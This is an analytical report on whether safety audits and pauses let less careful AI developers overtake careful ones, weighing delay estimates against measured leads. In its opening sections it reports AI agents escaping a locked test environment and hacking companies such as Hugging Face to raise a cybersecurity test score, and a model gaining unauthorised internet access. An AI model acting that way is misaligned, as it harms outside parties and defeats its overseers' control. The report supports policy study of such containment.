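# Do Safety Audits and Pauses Let Less Careful AI Developers Overtake?

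## What is being judged

Companies that build advanced AI sometimes stop work to find out what a system has done, or hold a new model back until someone has checked it. Critics object that each stop helps rivals who do not check, so the least careful developers will end up with the most powerful systems. They are criticising audit-based containment, in which a developer keeps an AI system confined and lets work continue only after people have examined the system's records, behaviour and surroundings.

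At least one developer with a reputation for caution shares the worry. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, promised in 2023 to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces how the company rewrote that promise in February 2026. In the current text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has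 strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make the same argument, it also promises to delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it promises no delay but says it would strongly consider a pause.

### From training to release

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Its developer first pre-trains it by running a huge amount of text and other data through a neural network and adjusting the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the network predicts the data well. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing software, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters towards whatever scored well. Throughout training, the developer saves and tests checkpoints, which are copies of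 the parameters at a given moment.

A model already runs code and uses tools during reinforcement learning and testing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, notes in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. It may therefore behave worse than the product customers eventually see, and accidents can happen long before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

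A developer's own staff use a model before the public gets it, often to build the next one. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) puts this period at weeks or months and gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which staff had for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

An audit can interrupt the work at any of these stages. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has delayed pre-training its next model until at least January. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, it says, this would be a safety case, a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A pause can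 also come after internal use has begun. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing staff access to a long-running model when it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught.

Many audits don't interrupt a developer's work. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen estimates that outside testers had access to snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before its launch in May 2024. OpenAI was still training the model for part of that time. Anthropic audits some of its internal models too, but the officer in charge can let staff use a model temporarily before the audit ends, and the company says the officer usually will. This report therefore uses "delay" to mean only how much later a developer reaches a given capability because of an audit or pause. A month-long pause may cause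 a month of delay, or a week, or more than a month if restarting is slow.

### Four kinds of stop

A forensic pause is a stop in training, testing or use after an incident, to find out what happened and fix the cause. OpenAI made one after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company halted research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Nobody can set the length of such a pause in advance, because it depends on what the investigators find.

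Checks before release are routine, and they delay a release only when the result is bad or the examiners want more time. OpenAI's safety committee has twice formally asked to delay a model, according to its chair's court testimony, published by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's nonprofit. A bad result can also restrict development. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had "critical" cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reports that OpenAI then halted any further work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. A developer that only delays a release loses revenue and the lessons of public use, but it can still use the model for capability research, which is work meant to make models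 more capable rather than to serve customers or make models safer.

A waiting period bars a developer, for a fixed time, from using a newly trained model to build more capable ones. Meanwhile, research continues with the best model that has completed its waiting period. According to Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry, and Anthropic has committed itself to 14. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) outlines a version in which the clock starts when the developer files a fingerprint of the model's exact parameters with an auditor, and the developer may keep training the model during the wait. Banning further training, annawang argues, would tempt developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Patel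 (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would require the developer to release the model to the public during the wait rather than keep it secret.

The broadest kind of stop is a general slowdown, which is not triggered by a particular incident or model and aims to slow the whole field. Advocates usually call this "pacing". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses the term to mean that companies would take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders would confirm it, and expressly excludes a halt to training. Others want an outright pause on capability research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares several rules for slowing the field, including one that limits researchers to models that are some months old and another that reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research. A general slowdown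 only makes sense if it binds every competing developer at once. A single company can carry out any of the other stops alone, and the fear of being overtaken applies most strongly to those.

### The chain of claims

People tend to state the objection in one breath, but it has four parts:

1. The audit delays the careful developer.
2. The delay is longer than that developer's lead, so a rival gets ahead.
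3. The rival who gets ahead is less careful.
4. The outcome is worse than it would have been without the audit.

The lead is the number of months by which a developer is ahead of a rival at their current speeds. If the lead is four months and an audit causes three weeks of delay, the developer loses some of its margin but stays in front. Catch-up time is how long the rival would need to draw level if the leader stopped completely. The two measures differ when the firms move at different speeds. For example, a rival that is where the leader was four months ago, and advances half as fast, needs eight months to cover the same ground. Catch-up time is the relevant limit for a full halt. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses a figure of about a year, and infers that a regulator can delay the leading developer by about a year without the developer being overtaken.

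A less careful developer is one that spends less time or effort on safety checks for a system of the same capability. Capability must be equal because a firm with a weaker model may reasonably test it less, since it can do less harm. If an audit lets an equally careful rival overtake, the audited firm loses money and market position, but safety does not decline.

The last claim is the one people most often take for granted. Without the audit, the original leader stays ahead with an unexamined system that still has any fault the audit would have found. A developer that skips its checks to stay ahead of careless rivals has become more like them. To establish that the audit made things worse, a critic has to show that the rival's system is more dangerous than the leader's unexamined one would have been.

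If any of the four claims is false, the objection fails in that case. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the whole chain about a 24 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). A one-in-four chance of handing a dangerous technology to a reckless builder would still be serious. Some versions of the worry also rest on weaker claims. Six audits that each cause three weeks' delay add up to 18 weeks, so together they can use up a four-month lead even though no single audit would. And a leader whose lead has shrunk from four months to one may feel unable to stop for the next audit, even though nobody has overtaken it.

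The chain also depends on an unstated assumption that rivals carry on as before. They might instead speed up when they see the leader stop, or use the time to make their own checks. If a law requires the stop, the activity may move from actors under the law to actors outside it, which is called displacement.

### Which race

Whether audits and pauses let a less careful developer overtake depends on who the rival is, which critics often leave unstated. In the race between the leading American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, a firm that stops alone stands to lose customers and investors to a competitor under the same laws. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin describes their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if both held back, but neither will do so without assurance about the other. He adds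 that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gives them a strong reason to avoid anything investors would see as falling behind.

The race between closed and open-weight developers works differently. A closed developer keeps its model's parameters on its own servers, so it can monitor use and withdraw the model. An open-weight developer lets anyone download and run the trained parameters, so nobody can recall the model. The important date in this race is when a capability becomes available to everyone, which may depend little on who reached it first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that withholding a system delays only those who have no other route to a similar capability. If skilled attackers find substitutes sooner than scattered defenders do, withholding the system delays the defenders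 more. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since casual misuse and irreversible losses can make withholding the better choice.

In the race between the United States and China, Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid squandering it. A pause can affect this race and the race between companies differently. If OpenAI pauses while another American firm is close behind, OpenAI may lose its place, but the American lead hardly changes. A law that slows all American firms equally reduces the national lead without changing the firms' order. In much of the public argument, people confuse the two races. They also conflate Chinese models with open-weight models because Chinese developers have published strong open-weight models, but a Chinese firm can keep its weights private and an American firm can publish its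 own.

### The positions in 2026

The most powerful supporters of the view that a slowdown would hand the lead to China are in Washington. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026) reports that President Trump answered calls for restraint with "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites two more officials. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge and that AI companies can regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, wanted to hold the companies accountable for what they make but stressed staying ahead. Bessent's position leaves room for audits that delay American companies by less than their lead. Even Johnson's remark was about a moratorium, which is a much bigger step than an audit.

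Advocates of a coordinated slowdown mostly accept the objection as it applies to a company acting alone. In a petition, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies cited "intense competitive pressure" and asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing development. In the first step of Amodei's plan, which Anthropic is taking by itself, a company admits embedded evaluators, outside examiners who have the kind of access an employee has. The next step is coordination among companies in democracies, and the last is agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead.

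Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this far too hopeful. He thinks the safety work needs many years and the American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate a deal with China. If the talks failed, he too would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing the race. He and Amodei both want to keep America from losing, and they disagree mainly about how much time safety takes. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* is more tentative, backing preparatory steps while stressing how little anyone knows about the coming speed-up.

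A third camp distrusts the motives of those calling for a slowdown. 虎嗅网's *美国AI巨头集体呼吁放慢前沿模型能力 背后是资本、安全与竞争的三重博弈* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argues that Anthropic would profit if its own safety methods became the industry standard, that OpenAI needs relief from ruinous spending, and that Elon Musk wants time for xAI to catch up. The essay also describes a fear among venture investors that the large AI companies will use safety thresholds to shut out newcomers. The Chinese experts whom Qi quotes think the slowdown camp and its American opponents both aim to contain China.

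Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to suit the firms they govern. The suspicion is reasonable, and a rule that only the largest firms could afford to follow would confirm it. But AI shares fell in the week after the leaders called for restraint, so the call had a financial cost for them. A company that would rather not stop also has a self-interested reason to say that stopping would only help someone worse.

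## Estimating how much delay a pause causes

The objection starts from the claim that an audit delays the careful developer. The simplest estimate is that the delay equals the pause, so a six-week stop puts a company six weeks behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, and forecasters have tried to estimate how much delay such stops cause. Their estimates of the delay range from about a twentieth of the pause to more than twice its length.

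### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents were attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut them down. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) dates the company's first training pause to late July. For two weeks, OpenAI did no reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and used the time to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring. The two weeks were over when OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, but its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra, the model that might have critical cyber capabilities, were still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued.

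OpenAI's "two-week pause" lasted longer than two weeks for some of its capability research. The company gave no restart date for the large run. It first wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment (that a model acts as its developers intend). The Astra jobs could restart once engineers had moved them to systems that met the new security standard, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

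On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access that it should not have had. OpenAI paused again, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models and no longer running them internally. The company said it would restart once it had confirmed that the gap in its controls was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, eleven days after the incident, with no internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, so more pauses may follow.

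Anthropic took longer to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company maintained it needed no pause on its most capable models as long as it followed its own safeguards. By the end of November it had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. It said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, smaller-scale research and development continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

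Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running trained models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Dozens had already moved. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers (filters that detect misuse) and limited internal use of one frontier model while it ran more tests.

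Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is a separate commitment. According to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), it covers every model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" but rules out only work meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic may therefore use a new model for safety research straight away. The company calls the arrangement an experiment and has not said how long the experiment will last.

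Apart from the waiting period, all these stops end when the company meets a condition. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, supports this approach. She thinks "pacing" means that companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that a fixed delay would miss the point. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, put more weight on predictability when he told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just ad hoc decisions to slow down. Toner's approach fits the purpose of an audit better, but it makes the length of the delay hard to forecast. Anthropic's six weeks, for instance, is only a minimum.

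### Why the delay differs from the pause

A company that stops one activity usually continues others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects "stopping or pausing AI development", and Anthropic has postponed one large training run from November to January while its researchers keep testing ideas in small ones. If they find better training methods in the meantime, the January run will use better methods than the November run would have, and Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

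A company's computing capacity also keeps growing during a pause, because chips it ordered long before still arrive. The postponed run can therefore be larger or finish sooner. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that when a policy restricts the computing power used for training, rapid progress follows only if the restriction ends suddenly and developers can largely get back to where they would have been. A short pause in a single run comes close to meeting both conditions.

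A chip shortage would be different, because developers would have no unused capacity to help them catch up afterward. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon, the length of task AI can complete. Progress therefore falls further behind the original trend for as long as the shortage lasts. The model assumes that better methods come from experiments that need computing power, which the paper acknowledges is open to dispute.

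Other effects make the delay longer than the pause. Restarting takes time, as OpenAI found with the Astra jobs. New safeguards also take up compute. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference it monitors, and this will continue long after the pause. It also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from meeting the new security standards, without saying how long the delays were. The investigation was probably cheap by comparison. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

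The largest effect may come from keeping a new model out of research. Suppose each new model lets a company do research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one. During a 14-day waiting period, researchers using the old model do work that would take about nine days with the new one, so they lose a little under five days. After six generations of models, they have lost 28 days, twice the length of one wait, even though research never stopped. If each model sped up research by only a tenth, six waits would delay research by about eight days.

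Häggström makes the stronger assumption that all progress stops during each 14-day wait, which gives a delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days over six generations. He is being deliberately generous to Anthropic, since he argues that even 84 days would be far too little.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it has historically, though METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If these estimates are right, withholding a company's best model from its researchers already slows their work appreciably, and the delay will grow as the models improve.

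### The AI Futures Project's conversions

Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has built a mathematical model of AI progress. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating coding and, later, superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI much better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. To estimate the effect of a pause, the forecasters compare the predicted dates with and without it.

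Lifland gives results for two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research and development. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, which can automate nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock separately ran the group's latest takeoff model to estimate when superintelligence would arrive.

| Stop | Milestone | Delay | Estimate by |
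|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | TED-AI | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Superhuman AI researcher | about 2 months | Lifland |
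| 60–90-day waiting period | TED-AI | about 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

These estimates come from a forecasting model and depend on what the forecasters put into it. Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes. He assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in an AI model, an assumption he calls generous. A rule that covered only major new models would cause less delay, because researchers could use small improvements immediately. The figures for the 14-day wait rest on the assumption that the company keeps it up throughout the takeoff, the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

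The waiting periods behave much as the 1.5-times example suggests. The delay starts close to the length of the wait and grows as the AI gets better, because researchers have gone without their best model more often and each withheld model would have helped them more. A longer wait causes slightly less delay for its length. By the time superintelligence arrives, each day of waiting has caused 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule and 2.1 days under the 60-day rule. This is probably because a long wait slows the whole takeoff, so the model researchers have to use is less far behind the new one.

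StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's view that a six-week delay is "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also says that Anthropic will not make up most of the lost time. For Anthropic's postponed pretraining run, Lifland's model gives a surprisingly short delay of two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

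Amodei and Lifland can both be right, because Amodei is talking about the delay to Anthropic's next model and Lifland about the delay to the date when AI becomes dangerous, which may be several models away. If Anthropic recovered a third of the six weeks, its next model would arrive four weeks late. By the time a later model reached the dangerous level, continued research and additional chips could have let Anthropic recover nearly all of those four weeks. So a rival might overtake Anthropic for a few weeks in 2027 without reaching dangerous capabilities first. Critics who fear that careless developers will build the most powerful systems should care more about the delay to dangerous AI, while customers and investors will notice the delay to the next model.

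Lifland's estimate of two or three days also covers only the postponed run. Moving more than 100 skilled people away from capability work might well delay Anthropic more than the postponement did, particularly if they stay away for years.

The model's assumptions about research affect the forecast arrival date more than any of these pauses. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of their model that separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at a large scale, which a company can check and train for. The second is knowing whether a better test score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. In this variant, TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if both improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes,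 but in February 2029 if the second improves at a sixth of that rate.

That one change moves the date by 20 months, four times the longest delay in the table. The delays aren't necessarily wrong by the same factor, because the forecasters compare two runs of one model and some errors cancel out. But a waiting period causes delay by withholding the speed-up that a new model brings, so if AI speeds up research less than the AI Futures Project thinks, each wait also causes less delay.

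### Gan's arrival-time formula

A company can also slow down without stopping, by using less of its computing capacity for capability research. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, derives a formula for the resulting delay. Gan built the underlying model to compare companies that race with companies that follow a common rule, but the formula also applies to a single company.

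The model covers the period from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to TED-AI. The letter F stands for capability, which rises from 0 at the start of this period to 1 at the end. K is the company's total computing capacity, which starts at K₀ and doubles every six months whatever the company does with it. The company divides this capacity among customers, safety research and capability research, and x is the share that goes to capability research. Capability then rises at the rate

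dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here φ(F) is the productivity of research when the company has a model of capability F. It captures how much AI helps AI research, and Gan sets it so that the same computing power yields ten times as much progress at the end of the period as at the start. The exponent ε measures how much extra computing power helps. Gan sets it at one half, so a company needs four times the computing power to double its research speed. Research capacity, (xK)^ε, therefore doubles every 12 months when x stays the same, and its monthly growth rate, γ, is (ln 2)/12.

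To find the arrival date T, Gan first divides both sides by φ(F), which leaves only research capacity on the right:

(1/φ(F)) × dF/dt = (xK₀)^ε × e^(γt)

The next step is to add up both sides from the start of the period to the arrival date. The left side becomes the integral of 1/φ(F) from F = 0 to F = 1. This is a fixed quantity, the total research that the company must get through, and it does not depend on how fast the company goes. The right side becomes

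(xK₀)^ε × (e^(γT) − 1)/γ

A company at full speed, with research share x₀ and arrival date T₀, must get through the same total. Setting the two right-hand sides equal removes K₀ and the γ in the denominator, and gives the formula:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

In Gan's example, a company at full speed spends half of its computing capacity on capability research and arrives after 18 months. Research capacity doubles every year, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.83, in that time. If the company cuts its research share to a quarter, x₀/x is 2 and its square root is about 1.41. The right side of the formula is then 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or about 3.59. Research capacity takes about 22.1 months to grow by that factor, so halving the research share delays arrival by 4.1 months.

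Halving the research share increases the time from 18 months to 22.1. The time would double to 36 months if computing capacity stayed fixed and research speed were proportional to it. With diminishing returns, half the computing power still gives 71 per cent of the speed, which alone lowers the figure to about 25.5 months. Growth in computing capacity accounts for the remaining reduction. Because capacity doubles every six months, a company that halves its research share has as much computing power for research as it would have had six months earlier without halving it. In this model, halving the share can therefore never cause a delay of more than six months, however long the takeoff lasts.

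Setting x to zero in the same equation for a time, while computing capacity keeps growing, gives the delay from a complete halt. A six-week halt in all capability research at the start of the takeoff delays TED-AI by about 15 days. The same halt at month 15, when a full-speed company is halfway up the capability scale, delays it by about five weeks. An early halt causes less delay because the company has little computing capacity to leave idle and later does the missed work with much more. Most of Anthropic's research continues during its postponement, which is consistent with Lifland's much smaller figure of two or three days.

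A permanent increase in research costs can delay a company more than a short pause does. If monitoring added 20 per cent to the cost of all a company's capability research, its 50 per cent share would buy only as much research as about 42 per cent did before, and by Gan's formula TED-AI would arrive about a month later. This is an upper estimate for OpenAI, because its 20 per cent applies only to the inference it monitors. Even a fraction of that month could exceed the delay from OpenAI's two-week pause, because growth in computing capacity would make up most of the two weeks if the pause came early.

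Gan describes the baseline numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of any company's capabilities. The 18-month takeoff comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so Gan's results do not independently confirm that group's forecasts. Gan also assumes the growth rate of computing capacity and the strength of diminishing returns. Halving the research share causes a delay of 3.3 months with a 12-month takeoff, 4.1 months with the baseline 18-month takeoff, and 5.4 months with a 36-month takeoff.

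The formula does not work for waiting periods. Its derivation requires the total amount of research to be the same at any speed, which is true only if researchers always use the company's newest model. During a waiting period they use an older one, so they are less productive at each level of capability and the total no longer cancels out. The delay then depends on how much better each new model is at research than the last, and forecasters have to simulate the takeoff step by step, as the AI Futures Project does.

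## Measuring the lead and who stands to gain

Whether a developer loses first place by delaying a few weeks depends on how far behind its rivals are. For open-weight models alone, published figures for the lag range from about two months to ten.

### How to measure a lead

Researchers usually measure a lead by giving rivals' models the same tests and finding when the leader first reached the follower's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on one scale. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind, although neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, and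 then it drops.

Release dates also don't account for unreleased models. Raschka points out that a company may have reached a score earlier with a model it kept private. A company that holds back a finished model for checks will therefore seem to lose ground even if its research is on schedule.

The measured lead depends at least as much on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, which inflates the scores of developers that filter their data less.

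Followers may also be closer in some skills than in others. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, on cyberattacks. It performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on long, multi-step attacks. AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open-weight models. But in April, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen. GLM-5.2 only matched models from before those jumps, so it was further behind in ability than one would expect from the lag in months.

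A small difference in scores can also amount to a long time. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of eight points, or four months. Eight points can look like a near-tie on a leaderboard. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the view that the performance gap between the United States and China has effectively closed. That is a reasonable reading of the scores, even though there is still a lead when it is measured in months.

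Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR data to measure the lag by the length of task that models can complete. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind. The task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so this lead means they can complete tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. For open-weight models it doubles every 3.9 months. If they kept up that pace after the closed developers stopped, they would catch up in about 3.1 months, less than their current lag. It is unclear whether they could keep up that pace with nobody ahead to learn from.

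Computing capacity indicates how fast each side can advance from here. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, this sevenfold advantage makes American research only about 2.7 times as fast. In an analysis based on 2025 figures, the AI Futures Project expected China to be only three to six months behind despite a fivefold American advantage. American capacity is also spread over many companies. Google, probably the American company with the most computing power, had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced capacity, OpenAI had 5 to 10 per cent, and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had barely 1 per cent. The AI Futures Project thought China could catch up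 or even take the lead if it concentrated its chips in one project better than America did.

### The leads in late 2026

The top American companies are the closest together. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index in late October. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September. That put Google about seven weeks behind Anthropic, the closest it had been to the frontier since February.

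According to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record score of 174 by 11 November, eight points above Fable 5.1, which had come out about ten weeks earlier. Open-weight models had needed about four months to make up eight points. As progress speeds up, the same difference in ability amounts to fewer months.

The latest figures for how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary by skill and country. Raschka finds that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is almost twice as far behind as Kimi. The best open-weight model in cybersecurity is GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares it with closed models on a cyber-skills version of Epoch's index.

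The most widely used estimate of the American lead over China comes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The estimate is a judgement by forecasters, not a benchmark result. An earlier Epoch AI comparison of models from 2023 to the end of 2025 gives a similar average but a wider range.

| Follower | How measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, behind Anthropic | Epoch index, October 2026 | about 7 weeks | scores from Mantell and Stewart |
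| Best open-weight model (Kimi, Chinese) | Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Ergo) | Artificial Analysis index, 3 December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight model in cybersecurity | Epoch cyber index, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| China, behind the United States | Forecasters' judgement, August 2026 | 4–8 months | AI Futures Project |
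| China, behind the United States | Epoch index, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | Epoch AI |

Kimi is a Chinese model, so on Raschka's index the American lead in released models was at most 93 days, which is below the AI Futures Project's range. The lead in cybersecurity was probably about twice as long. Critics and defenders of audits can therefore each cite a credible estimate that supports their view.

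A 14-day waiting period causes a four-week delay, which is much shorter than any of Lifland's estimates of the lead over China in reaching top-expert-dominating AI. A 60-to-90-day period causes a delay of 3.5 to 5 months, which could use up a lead at the low end of those estimates. Even four weeks is more than half of Anthropic's estimated lead over Google. A company that adopted the longer waiting period while its competitors did not could expect to be overtaken.

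### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American developers halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from using algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the leader stops, the follower can still copy its existing work, but as the gap narrows, there is less left to copy and the follower has to do more of the work itself.

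Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, expresses this as an equation. G is the gap in capability when the leader halts, and a is the progress the follower makes each month by its own research. The follower also learns from the leader, which closes a share d of the remaining gap each month. Gan calls this diffusion. After the halt, the gap therefore shrinks at the rate

a + dG

Own research removes a fixed amount each month, while diffusion removes less and less as G falls. To find the catch-up time T, rewrite the rate as d × (G + a/d). The quantity in brackets then shrinks at a constant percentage rate, like a radioactive substance, so after t months only a fraction e^(−dt) of it remains. It starts at G + a/d. When the follower draws level the gap is zero, so only a/d is left:

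(G + a/d) × e^(−dT) = a/d

Dividing both sides by a/d and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/d) × ln(1 + dG/a)

This agrees with the first proposition in Gan's paper, where δ is the diffusion rate. The ratio dG/a is what the follower learns from the leader divided by what it works out for itself, both measured at the moment of the halt.

The lead in months comes from the same quantities. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was covering a + dG each month, so it was G/(a + dG) months behind. Dividing T by this lead, and writing u for dG/a, gives

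catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If u is 3.9, about 80 per cent of the follower's progress comes from the leader. The natural logarithm of 4.9 is about 1.59, and 4.9 × 1.59 / 3.9 is about 2, so a follower six months behind needs about twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. The follower slows to 60 per cent of its original speed when half the gap is left, and to 20 per cent just before it draws level.

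### What one stop costs, and what many cost

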